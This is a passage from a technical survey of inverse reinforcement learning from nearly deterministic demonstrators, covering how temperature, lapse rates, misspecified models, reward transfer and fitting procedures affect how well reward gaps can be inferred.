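The two models also lead to opposite conclusions about a rare action. If an observer sees an action once in a million visits, its implied gap is zero under the optimal model of Metelli and colleagues, but about 1.38 under the Boltzmann-rational model at λ = 0.1.

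*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the soft values of the k actions in a state differ by at most Γ, every action has probability at least 1/(1 + (k − 1)exp(Γ/λ)), where λ is the temperature. This lower bound keeps the logarithms in the reward formula finite, but it shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. The paper's error bounds avoid this exponential dependence because they weight each action by how often the demonstrator takes it.

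An unseen action's gap also has an upper limit if rewards are assumed to be bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no gap can exceed 10. An action that never appears in a million visits at λ = 0.1 then has a gap between 1.27 and 10, and the demonstrations give almost no information about where in that range it lies.

Adding demonstrators who are known to be slightly suboptimal does not remove the dependence on rare actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on how much value each of them loses. An action that such a demonstrator takes often must therefore have a small gap, but a rarely taken action could have a large gap without pushing the total loss over the limit. π_min now describes how rarely the suboptimal demonstrators take their actions. When the ratio of the largest permitted loss to π_min is fixed,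 one of the paper's lower bounds on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/π_min. The observer must also know π_min in advance to calculate how many samples the proposed algorithm needs.

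## When the lost information matters

By these counts, a cold demonstrator reveals its reward very slowly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* appears to show the reverse. Its bounds on the squared error of the inferred reward contain a factor of λ², so halving the temperature should help as much as collecting four times as much data. The two results are compatible because they concern different errors, and which error matters depends on what the observer will use the reward for.

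### Error bounds that shrink with the temperature

The method is for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with a known temperature, and it has three steps:

- Estimate the policy from one long trajectory by penalised maximum likelihood, considering only policies that give every action at least some minimum probability α.
- Compute λ log π̂(a|s) from the estimated policy π̂. This is one of the rewards that would produce π̂.
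- Add the shaping term that makes the mean square of this reward as small as possible. The mean weights each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits the state and takes the action in the long run.

The last step picks a single reward from the shaping class. The error in the theorems is the difference between this reward and the one the same step would pick for the true policy, measured with the same weights. Because the step is an orthogonal projection, it cannot increase the error.

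Theorem 4.5 covers any sufficiently simple class of policies. If the class contains the true policy and there is no penalty, the squared error is at most about

λ² L² D log(N/α) t/N, with L = log(1/α) + 2,

ignoring constants and the terms for the confidence level and the starting state. Here N is the number of steps, D roughly counts the parameters of the policy class, and t is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting point hardly matters.

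Theorem 4.8 applies this result to states that fill a d-dimensional cube, with action values that vary smoothly across it and neural networks as the policy class. For k actions and values of smoothness b, the bound is proportional to (λ²k/N)^(2b/(d+2b)), ignoring logarithmic factors and the mixing time. By Theorem 4.10, no method can achieve a better rate in N and λ.

### What the weighted average leaves out

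For a rare action with probability π and gap g, the squared error of λ log π̂ after N visits to the state is about λ²/(Nπ), which grows like exp(g/λ), as in the previous section. The expert-weighted norm multiplies this error by π, which cancels the exponential and leaves λ²/N. Summing the weighted errors over all k actions gives about λ²(k − 1)/N, however large the gaps are.

With a gap of 1 and a million visits, cooling the demonstrator from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 reduces the root-mean-square weighted error from 0.001 to 0.0001 but raises the standard error of the gap from 0.002 to 0.015.

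The factor of λ² appears even if the observer has no data. Since π(log π)² never exceeds 0.54, estimating a reward of zero for every action gives a weighted squared error of at most 0.54kλ². For a gap of 1 at λ = 0.1, the root-mean-square error of this estimate is 0.0067. Reversing the sign of the gap, which makes the wrong action look better, gives an error of only 0.013.

The weighted error shrinks with the temperature partly because the target does. In this norm the squared size of the true reward is about g² exp(−g/λ). Dividing the squared error λ²/N by it gives a relative error of

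(λ/g)² exp(g/λ)/N,

which agrees with the sample-size formula of the previous section.

### Where the constants hide the temperature

The factor of λ² in Theorem 4.5 is also less helpful than it looks, because α depends on the temperature. It is the minimum probability from the previous section, which shrinks like exp(−Γ/λ) when the soft values of the actions in a state span a range Γ. At low temperature log(1/α) is therefore about Γ/λ. This logarithm enters the bound three times, twice through L and once through log(N/α). Substituting it gives roughly

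Γ² D (log N + Γ/λ) t/N.

The bound no longer has the λ² factor, and it grows as λ falls. With Γ = 1.9, two actions and a million steps, halving the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the bound by about 40%, whereas λ² alone would suggest a fourfold reduction. The term Γ/λ exceeds log N when Γ is greater than λ log N, which is when some gaps are too large to measure from N visits.

The observer can recover the gain by setting α = 1/N at every temperature. The policy class may then exclude the true policy, but it can contain one close enough to add only about k/N to the bracketed error in the theorem. Every logarithm is then of order log N, so the bound is again proportional to λ², up to powers of log N. The improvement in the expert-weighted norm is therefore real, but it implies little about unseen actions. The method gives each unseen action the minimum probability 1/N and so infers a gap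 of about λ log N, however large the true gap is.

Theorem 4.8 states that its hidden constants do not depend on λ, but the proof holds λ fixed and absorbs log(1/α) into them. The proof therefore supports the rate as N grows at a given temperature, but does not show what happens when λ falls with N fixed.

The lower bound in Theorem 4.10 also does not show how hard it is to learn from a near-deterministic demonstrator. Its proof uses demonstrators whose policies are close to uniform. Their soft values differ by at most λ between actions, so no action is more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another.

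The theorem can also depend on temperature through the mixing time t. Suppose staying has a reward of 1 in both states of the example and moving has a reward of 0. Each state then has a gap of 1, and a cold demonstrator stays in its starting state for a long time. The mixing time is about 15,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 340 million at λ = 0.05, and the theorem requires at least twice that many steps. In the original example, the demonstrator returns from B almost at once, so mixing is fast, but B then has almost no weight in the norm.

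### Uses in the same environment

An observer who wants an optimal policy for the demonstration environment can use any reward in the optimal-action class, whatever the sizes of the gaps. The observer may not even need a reward, since a cold enough demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is optimal.

The feasible set is too large even for this purpose. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 51 that if an optimal demonstrator may leave out some of its best actions, its policy might not determine which policies are optimal. For example, if such a demonstrator stays in A and returns from B, the observer may choose the constant reward, under which leaving A is as good as staying.

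Comparing other policies does require knowing the gaps, as the earlier example of a policy that never moves showed. The expert-weighted error bounds only the mistake in estimating the demonstrator's own average reward. For a policy that always takes an action the demonstrator takes with probability π, the squared error can be 1/π times as large.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, the loss from using an inferred reward in an environment depends on how sensitive the best policy there is to errors in the reward. The same sensitivity determines how much demonstrations from that environment reveal about the reward.

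A single choice between two actions shows why this matters. Let p be the probability of the worse action and Δ a small error in the inferred gap. An agent that acts on the inferred gap loses about

p(1 − p)Δ²/(2λ)

in reward plus entropy bonus. After N visits, Δ² is about λ²/(Np(1 − p)). The factors of p(1 − p) cancel, and the expected loss is λ/(2N). In the same environment, the gaps that the observer measures badly are the ones that hardly affect the policy.

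Now suppose the environment changes so that the worse action becomes better by a known amount and the two actions nearly tie. The error in the gap stays the same, but the sensitivity rises from p(1 − p)/λ to 1/(4λ). The loss grows by a factor of 1/(4p(1 − p)). For an original gap of 1, this factor is 5,500 at λ = 0.1 and 120 million at λ = 0.05. (The calculation assumes enough visits to observe some errors.)

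### When the environment changes

If "stay" is no longer available in state A of the two-state example, an agent in B can either stay there forever or alternate between the two states. Relative to the old optimal values, staying forever loses g_B at every step, or 10g_B in total. Alternating loses g_A at every second step, or 4.74g_A in total. Staying in B is better if g_A is more than 2.11 times g_B.

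The true gaps are 1.9 and 0.4, so the agent should stay in B, for a total of 5. If the reward for staying in B were −5, the gaps would be 1.9 and 5.9 and the agent should alternate, for a total of 0. Both rewards belong to the feasible set of the original optimal policy. The agent loses 5 if it alternates when the true reward for staying in B is 0.5, and 50 if it stays when that reward is −5.

The observer does not need to know both gaps exactly. With a million visits to each state at λ = 0.1, the data show that g_B is 0.4 and that g_A is at least 1.27, so the ratio g_A/g_B is at least 3.2 and the agent should stay. With the same number of visits at λ = 0.01, the data usually show only that both gaps are at least 0.13, which is not enough to determine whether the agent should stay.

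Removing an action leaves the transitions of the others unchanged, so shaping remains harmless and the gaps are still enough for the observer. If the transitions or the discount factor change, even exact gaps are not enough. The table shows the best action in B under five rewards, each listed in the order A stay, A go, B return, B stay. In one environment, "return" succeeds only 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B. In another, the discount factor is 0.4 instead of 0.9.

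| Reward | Original gaps g_A, g_B | Original environment | No "stay" in A | Return succeeds 30% of the time | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0.5 (true) | 1.9, 0.4 | return | stay | return | stay |
| 0, −1.9, 0, −0.4 | 1.9, 0.4 | return | stay | return | return |
| 1, 1.8, −2, 0.3 | 1.9, 0.4 | return | stay | stay | stay |
| 1, 0, 0, 0.8 | 1.9, 0.1 | return | stay | stay | stay |
| 1, 0, 0, −5 | 1.9, 5.9 | return | return | return | return |

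The rewards with gaps of 1.9 and 0.4 belong to the same shaping class, but they lead to different optimal actions in B when returning becomes unreliable or the discount factor falls. An observer who picks the rewards 1, 1.8, −2, 0.3 will stay in B when returning succeeds 30% of the time. Under the true reward, staying earns a total of 5, compared with 7.3 for trying to return.

To see why, let v be the function that shapes one reward into another, T and γ the old transitions and discount factor, and T′ and γ′ the new ones. The shaping term, calculated in the old environment, is v(s) − γE_T[v(s′)]. We can rewrite it as

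(v(s) − γ′E_T′[v(s′)]) + (γ′E_T′[v(s′)] − γE_T[v(s′)]).

The first bracket is shaping in the new environment, so it doesn't change the optimal policy, but the second is an extra reward that can. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −2 turns the true reward into 1, 1.8, −2, 0.3. When returning fails 70% of the time, each attempt to return gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.7 × (−2) = −1.26, which is enough to make staying in B look better.

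### Limits on transfer at any temperature

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures can be as bad as possible. To compare two rewards, they remove the differences due to shaping and redistribution, scale what remains of each reward to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. A final value of 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

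Theorems 54 and 55 concern a change in the discount factor γ. They apply to every demonstrator whose behaviour is unaffected by reward shaping, provided that the choice of action in some state influences the next state. For any change in γ, however small, some rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy have different optimal policies under the new discount factor, and the greatest distance between fitting rewards is 1.

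The decomposition above explains the result. If only the discount factor changes, the extra reward is (γ′ − γ)E_T[v(s′)], and v can be as large as we like. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 and setting v(B) to 1,000 subtracts 10 from the reward of every action that leads to B, which is ten times the largest reward in the original example. Setting v(B) to −1,000 adds 10 instead.

Theorems 52 and 53 reach the same conclusion for changes in the transition probabilities, but they rely on rewards that may depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate illustrate them with a slippery grid on which an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any step with a rightward component, −1 for any with a leftward component and 0 otherwise. A second gives −1 for a step straight right and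 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the opposite signs on the left. Both average 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid that is not slippery, moving right is optimal under the first reward function, but moving left is optimal under the second.

Shaping a next-state reward remains harmless when the transitions change, because the term −γv(s′) depends on where the agent actually arrives. A shaped reward of the form R(s,a) instead includes the average of v under the old transitions, so shaping can do the same damage as redistribution does on the slippery grid.

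These are worst cases over rewards of unlimited size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the rewards and obtain a more favourable result in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call an inferred reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy in each environment loses at most ε under the true reward, counting the entropy bonus. Their Theorem 3.11 shows that a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to others with similar transitions. Apart from estimation error, the bound on the loss is proportional to D² sin² θ, where D is now the largest distance between two allowed rewards. The angle θ measures how differently shaping works in the two environments and goes to zero as their transitions become the same.

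Exact transfer is still not possible with one demonstrator. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that it requires knowing the reward up to a constant if the new transitions can vary freely, even within a small neighbourhood of the old ones. The observer must therefore rule out every other kind of shaping, either by restricting the possible rewards or by gathering data from several environments.

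### Transfer guarantees at low temperature

Data from more than one environment can remove the ambiguity from shaping, but the guarantees still deteriorate as the demonstrators cool. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider two maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators with the same reward in sufficiently different environments. They assume that the observer finds a reward under which both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal, and they bound the loss in any other environment by a multiple of ε̂. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the multiple contains the factor

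exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))).

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, this is exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The exponent is the largest gap the reward bound allows, 2R/(1 − γ) = 20, divided by the temperature λ. As with the sample sizes, the exponential arises because a large change in a very rare action's reward barely alters how close to optimal the demonstrator appears.

The number is probably far too pessimistic for most problems. In the two-state example, the largest gap is 1.9, not 20. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their conditions are sufficient for the worst case, and they have not shown that the constants are necessary.

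Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also find that the exponential growth depends on how the demonstrator values randomness. If the bonus is the Tsallis entropy instead, bad actions become rare more slowly, and the corresponding multiple grows only as a power of 1/λ. With no bonus, a small ε̂ no longer implies that the inferred reward is close to the true one, even up to shaping. They therefore expect similar guarantees for optimal demonstrators to be hard to obtain without further assumptions about the reward.

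## Why small errors in the noise model matter more at low temperature

So far we have assumed that the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator makes mistakes. A real demonstrator may also press the wrong button or lose concentration, and such lapses can be just as likely when they forfeit a lot of reward as when they forfeit a little. A few lapses hardly change the error rates at high temperature, but at low temperature other errors are so rare that nearly every recorded error may be a lapse. An observer who treats those errors as evidence about value then infers the wrong reward.

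### A demonstrator who lapses 1% of the time

Suppose that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator lapses on 1% of its choices and picks one of two actions at random. If it would take the worse action with probability p without lapses, it now takes it with probability

p′ = 0.99p + 0.005.

An observer who does not know about the lapses calculates the gap as λ log((1 − p′)/p′). The table shows the result with unlimited data.

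| True gap | Inferred at λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1.9 | 1.87 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.1, fitting a Boltzmann model that ignores lapses gives a gap of 0.53 whether the true gap is 1.0 or 1.9. Without lapses, the demonstrator would take the worse action about once in 22,000 visits if the gap were 1.0 and once in 180 million if it were 1.9. With lapses, it does so about once in 200 visits in either case, so the inferred gap depends almost entirely on the lapse rate.

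If the demonstrator lapses at rate ε, the observer cannot infer a gap larger than λ log(2/ε − 1). An observer can measure gaps up to about λ log N from N visits, so a 1% lapse rate limits the observer to roughly the range that 200 visits would give, however long the record is.

Without lapses, λ log π(a|s) converges to minus the true gap as the temperature λ goes to zero. A fixed lapse rate keeps log π(a|s) bounded, so every inferred gap goes to zero and, in the limit, the observer infers a reward under which all actions tie.

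### Why more data do not help

Sampling error shrinks as the record grows, but the error from lapses stays the same. In a million visits at λ = 0.1, a lapsing demonstrator takes the action whose true gap is 1.9 about 5,000 times. The observer then infers a gap of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.0014, which is precise but wrong. Without lapses, the observer would probably have seen no errors and correctly concluded that the gap exceeds 1.27.

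An observer can correct for lapses only if they know the lapse rate very accurately. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 1.0 with 1% lapses produces the same behaviour as an arbitrarily large gap with 1.009% lapses. Even an observer who knows the rate exactly needs about 10 million visits to distinguish a gap of 1.0 from one of 1.9 by two standard errors.

An observer cannot recover the lapse rate from the demonstrator's policy if the rewards are unrestricted. With n states and k actions, the policy has n(k − 1) independent probabilities, but the unknowns are n(k − 1) gaps plus the lapse rate. For any lapse rate below k times the smallest action probability, some reward fits the policy. Suppose the observer knows only that the rate is at most 2%, while the true rate is 1% and the true gap is 1.9. At λ = 1 the gap must lie between 1.87 and 1.93, but at λ = 0.1 it could be anything above 0.53.

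### A wrong temperature

Assuming the wrong temperature does much less damage. If the observer assumes λ̂ instead of λ, every inferred gap is λ̂/λ times the true one. The ratios between gaps don't change, so the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are both robust to an error of any size in this parameter.

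The temperature must be the same in every state, though. If the demonstrator's temperature in state B is a third of its temperature in state A, an observer who assumes A's temperature everywhere infers a gap of 1.2 in B instead of 0.4.

A wrong temperature can also matter when there is little data or the candidate rewards have a fixed scale. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people giving feedback in grid worlds, with 1,000 candidate rewards. For each simulated person, they estimated β = 1/λ from five responses to each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. This worked almost as well as knowing β and, when the feedback was very noisy, much better than assuming β = 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

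Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by proving that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose an observer considers only two possible gaps in state A, 0.5 and the true 1.9, and sees one departure in 200 visits, the average for a 1% lapse rate. This record favours the wrong gap by about 300,000 to 1 if the observer assumes λ = 0.1, but favours the true gap by about 10²⁴ to 1 if the assumed λ is 0.5.

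Their Proposition 1, another part of the explanation, does not hold in general. It states that after an optimal choice, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any assumed β. The proof leaves out the normalising sum, which also depends on the reward. A reward with larger gaps between the optimal choice and the alternatives makes that choice more likely than the true reward does.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from people's comparisons of a model's outputs. The usual method assumes one fixed β, so it treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. The paper proposes changing β to give less weight to comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias. In the example above, giving the departure its own temperature of 1 would reduce its log-likelihood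 penalty under the true gap from 19 to about 2, but the observer would need some other reason to suspect that choice.

### What the models tolerate exactly

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the assumed model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies the same way. Theorems 56 to 59 cover every entry in the table of their results except the maximum-causal-entropy one for optimal policies, which follows from a more general lemma.

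| Assumed model | Tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Tolerated if the ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | any demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability and exactly the best actions most often | only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | any demonstrator whose policy fits some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one | only a wrong temperature |
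| Optimal | nothing | nothing |

The error in the temperature may even vary with the reward, so a demonstrator can be more careful when more is at stake overall. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier version of this work, ranks the maximum-causal-entropy model between the other two for robustness.

The optimal model tolerates no departure from the policy it predicts. Suppose the observer assumes that the demonstrator splits its choices evenly among all the best actions. The observer then infers the right optimal actions only if it sees an even split among exactly those actions, as the model predicts. Any other demonstrator either misleads the observer or does something the model rules out, such as choosing something other than A once in 200 visits. Even when the model is right, the observer usually cannot infer the ranking, because optimal behaviour does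 not determine it.

The lapsing demonstrator satisfies the weaker standard under the Boltzmann-rational model. Lapses move each probability towards 1/2 but never past it, so the better action remains more likely. A demonstrator who takes the best action 99.5% of the time, whatever the gap, also satisfies it. An observer can therefore find the optimal policy from behaviour that contains no information about the size of any gap.

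The lapsing demonstrator fails the stronger standard. At λ = 0.1, the observer infers gaps of 0.53 in A and 0.38 in B, a ratio of 1.4, when the true ratio is 4.75. If "stay" is no longer available in A, an agent in B should stay there whenever the ratio exceeds 2.11. An agent that uses the gaps inferred at λ = 0.1 will alternate between the states and earn a total reward of 0 rather than 5. At λ = 1, the inferred ratio is 4.72, and the agent correctly stays.

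None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. The discount factor result requires that actions affect the next state in at least one state. These failures occur at every temperature.

### Small changes to the policy

The exact standards do not distinguish small errors from large ones. For example, the lapsing demonstrator fails the stronger standard even at λ = 1, where the inferred gaps are almost right. Skalse and Abate therefore also measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when they give identical rankings of policies and 1 when they give opposite rankings.

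If the demonstrator's policy always stays within a distance δ of the policy that the model predicts, then by Theorem 71 the error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to be at most E exactly when any two rewards more than E apart produce policies more than δ apart. Theorem 72 shows that no continuous model meets this condition for any E below 1 and any positive δ.

The proof uses rewards close to zero. It multiplies any reward that does not make all policies equally good by a small positive number and by the negative of that number. The two resulting rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, but both lead to almost uniform choice. In the two-state example at λ = 1, with multipliers of 0.001 and −0.001, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves A with probability 0.4995 and 0.5003, respectively. A tiny change in the policy could therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

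Theorem 72 thus concerns rewards that are small relative to the temperature. Multiplying the rewards by 0.001 at λ = 1 has the same effect on behaviour as raising λ to 1,000, so the proof describes a very hot demonstrator and establishes nothing about large rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards so close to zero may be unlikely. However, they prove in Theorem 84 that requiring every reward to have a fixed size does not solve the problem, because a large shaping term makes the reward larger without changing its tiny gaps.

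Large rewards cause a different failure, in which rewards that rank some policies differently produce nearly identical behavior. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, 0, 0, −5 are an example. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves their rankings and the distance between them unchanged, but as that number grows, the demonstrator's policies under the two rewards converge to the same optimal policy. At λ = 1 with a multiplier of 100, their action probabilities differ by at most 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The distance between these rewards is below 1, since rewards with the same optimal policies cannot rank all policies in opposite orders unless every policy ties.

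In a two-action state, 1% lapses never change a probability by more than 0.005. When the gaps are small relative to λ, lapses shrink them all by about 1% and barely affect the ranking, but lapses make large gaps indistinguishable. The harm in the lapse example therefore comes from large rewards, not from the case that Theorem 72 covers.

Comparisons between options are sensitive in a similar way. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score and sets the log-odds of a preference equal to the difference in scores. Suppose people prefer option i to k with probability 0.99 and k to j with probability 0.02. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers two trained models that estimate the first probability as 0.9801 and 0.9999. The first model predicts that people prefer i to j with probability 0.50. For the second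 model, the paper reports 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.

### When a better model gives a better reward

A guarantee is possible under stronger assumptions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with curvature of at least c. They prove that the expected squared error of the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one.

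We can apply this bound to a choice between two actions. The unknown parameter is the gap between them, which lies between 0 and 1.9. At λ = 1 with 1% lapses, c is about 0.08. For a true gap of 1.9, the bound allows a squared error of up to 0.0015, and the actual error with unlimited data is 0.0010.

At λ = 0.1 the guarantee no longer applies, because the log-probability of the worse action stops being concave once the gap exceeds about 2.65λ and it starts to level off toward log 0.005. Even if the model error preserved concavity, c could not exceed about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound would multiply the divergence by at least 3.6 million.

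Hong and colleagues also show that inference can fail badly without the concavity assumption. For any data set with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. They consider this construction unlikely in practice because it changes the demonstrator's probabilities only around the actions in the data.

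Their experiments support this more optimistic view. They recorded 10 people playing a lunar-landing game, trained a policy to imitate them, and inferred the location of the landing pad using models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred location fell as the model approached the imitation policy. In their simulations, small errors in the model also produced small errors in the reward. These experiments varied the size of the bias but not the temperature, so they do not show whether the result holds when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic.

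Chan and colleagues assumed a low temperature, with β = 10. Applying this model to demonstrators with other defects harmed inference far more than the defects themselves did. For example, a demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead may go to a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further away. The observer wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not much larger. The comparison used only one assumed temperature, so it does not show how much of the harm came from setting that temperature low.

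### How noisy human choices are

How much this matters for people depends on their temperatures and lapse rates. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) reports parameter values for 23 people who learned from rewards and punishments. The fitted model updates each option's value after every outcome and then applies the exponential choice rule. β was 3.85 ± 1.82 for rewards and 4.14 ± 1.22 for punishments, which corresponds to temperatures of about 0.26 and 0.24 in the task's units.

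At λ = 0.26, a person would choose an option that is worse by 1 about 2% of the time. If that person also lapsed 1% of the time, an observer who ignored the lapses would infer a gap of 0.94 when the true gap is 1, and 1.35 when it is 2. The choice rule used for the fit has no lapse term, so any lapses in the data would have made the fitted temperature too high.

Choice data may not separate lapses from temperature well. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* tested whether adding a lapse rate improved a model of people's choices in a task with changing reward probabilities. The model with lapses was estimated to predict new choices slightly worse, but the difference was 31 with a standard error of 43, so the data do not clearly favour either model. The choice rule in *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization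 task* includes lapses in the same form as the example above, but with four actions. It has no separately fitted temperature, because errors in perceiving the stimulus already produce the graded mistakes that a temperature would.

Lapses may also depend on value. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, an animal study, compares random lapses with a model in which the animal deliberately tries options it is unsure about, more often when their expected rewards are higher. If people do the same, subtracting a constant lapse rate would remove some evidence about value along with the noise.

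## What reward-learning algorithms return from near-deterministic data

When an action never appears in the data, the reward-learning algorithm's rule determines the gap it infers for that action. We can compare the common rules using the earlier example of a state with a best action and two others, here called b and c, whose true gaps are 0.5 and 1. Every action leads back to the same state, so a gap is the difference between two rewards, and the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are identical here.

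### Maximum likelihood

If there are only two actions and the demonstrator always takes the better one, a larger estimated gap g between them always fits the data better, so the result depends on when the fitting stops. If the algorithm starts from g = 0 and runs gradient descent on the average negative log-likelihood with a step size of λ², each step adds λ/(1 + exp(g/λ)) to the estimate, which is about λ log t after t steps. At λ = 0.1, that is 0.69 after 1,000 steps and 1.38 after a million. The largest gap that can be measured from N visits is similarly about λ log N, but extra steps raise the estimate without adding information.

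The ratios between the fitted gaps converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when logistic regression can separate the outcomes perfectly, the fitted parameters grow without limit but their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. For a given length of the parameter vector, this solution makes the smallest gap as large as possible. An unseen action with gap g affects the gradient in proportion to its predicted probability, about exp(−g/λ), so late in the fitting almost all of the gradient comes from the actions with the smallest gaps. The direction converges slowly. For almost all data sets, its error after t steps shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

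The result extends to more than two classes, so it covers b and c. If each action has its own reward and the record contains neither b nor c, the maximum-margin direction gives them equal gaps, although c's true gap is twice b's.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the ratio depends on the features' units. Suppose b and c both take an hour longer than the best action, but b uses one litre more fuel than the best action and c uses three litres more. The maximum-margin weights make c's gap twice as large as b's, which happens to be right. If we record time in minutes instead, the ratio becomes 1.0006, so refitting in different units is a useful check.

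Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the limiting direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that the maximum-margin result also fails for losses with polynomial tails. A demonstrator whose bonus is the sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities produces such a loss, because its error probabilities fall only in proportion to λ/g.

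### Does the maximum-margin result hold for sequential problems?

The theorem assumes that the log-odds are linear in the fitted parameters. In a sequential problem, the soft values are nonlinear in the rewards, and there seems to be no published proof that gradient descent has the same limit in general.

The problem looks tractable when transitions are deterministic and the horizon is finite. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximum likelihood is then equivalent to the convex problem of finding the reward that makes the demonstrations least suboptimal. A trajectory's log-probability is its total reward minus the soft value of its starting state, all divided by λ. With linear rewards, maximum likelihood is therefore logistic regression with one class per trajectory, so the theorem should carry over. With random transitions, the likelihood is no longer convex in general.

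If we limit the size of the reward instead of stopping gradient descent early, we can derive a general result from the earlier bounds on the maximum-causal-entropy policy. Take a reward R of length 1 and multiply it by B. Let m be the smallest gap under R of any action that the demonstrator passed over in a visited state. The predicted probability of each such action is exp(−Bg/λ) times a factor that lies between fixed positive limits. When m is positive and B is large, the negative log-likelihood therefore lies between

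c₁ exp(−Bm/λ) and c₂ exp(−Bm/λ),

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on R or B. For the best-fitting reward of length B, m can fall short of its largest possible value by at most (λ/B) log(c₂/c₁). This shortfall vanishes as B grows, so the fit approaches a maximum-margin reward. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues with the corresponding result for logistic models whose penalty goes to zero.

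In the two-state example, the maximum-margin reward makes g_A and g_B equal if we measure length by the sum of squared rewards. An agent that uses this reward would again choose wrongly if "stay" were no longer available in A.

### Penalties and limits

Users often add a penalty or a limit on the parameters to keep the fit finite. The guarantees in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assume that the parameters lie in a ball of known radius. If there are two actions and the demonstrator never errs, maximum likelihood then returns the largest reward gap that the ball allows. An estimate on the boundary suggests that the limit determined the result.

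A quadratic penalty has a less visible effect. If we add cg²/2 to the total negative log-likelihood of a million error-free visits at λ = 0.1, the fitted gap is 1.14 for c = 100, 1.57 for c = 1 and 2.00 for c = 0.01, whatever the true gap is. When the true gap is 0.4, by contrast, a million visits contain so many errors that the same changes in c move the estimate by less than 0.0001. Refitting with several values of c therefore shows which gaps the data determine.

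### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir's method multiplies the Boltzmann-rational likelihood by a prior over rewards and samples from the resulting posterior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta distributions among the priors Ramachandran and Amir suggested.

When a demonstrator choosing between two actions makes no errors in N visits, the likelihood is close to 0 for gaps well below λ log N and close to 1 for gaps well above it. The posterior is therefore roughly the prior restricted to gaps above λ log N. The table compares four priors on the gap at λ = 0.1.

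| Prior on the gap | Prior mean | Posterior mean after a million visits without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 | 0.80 | 1.86 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.42 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 5 | 5.72 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 50 | 50.7 |

If the true gap is 0.4, all four priors give a posterior mean of about 0.400.

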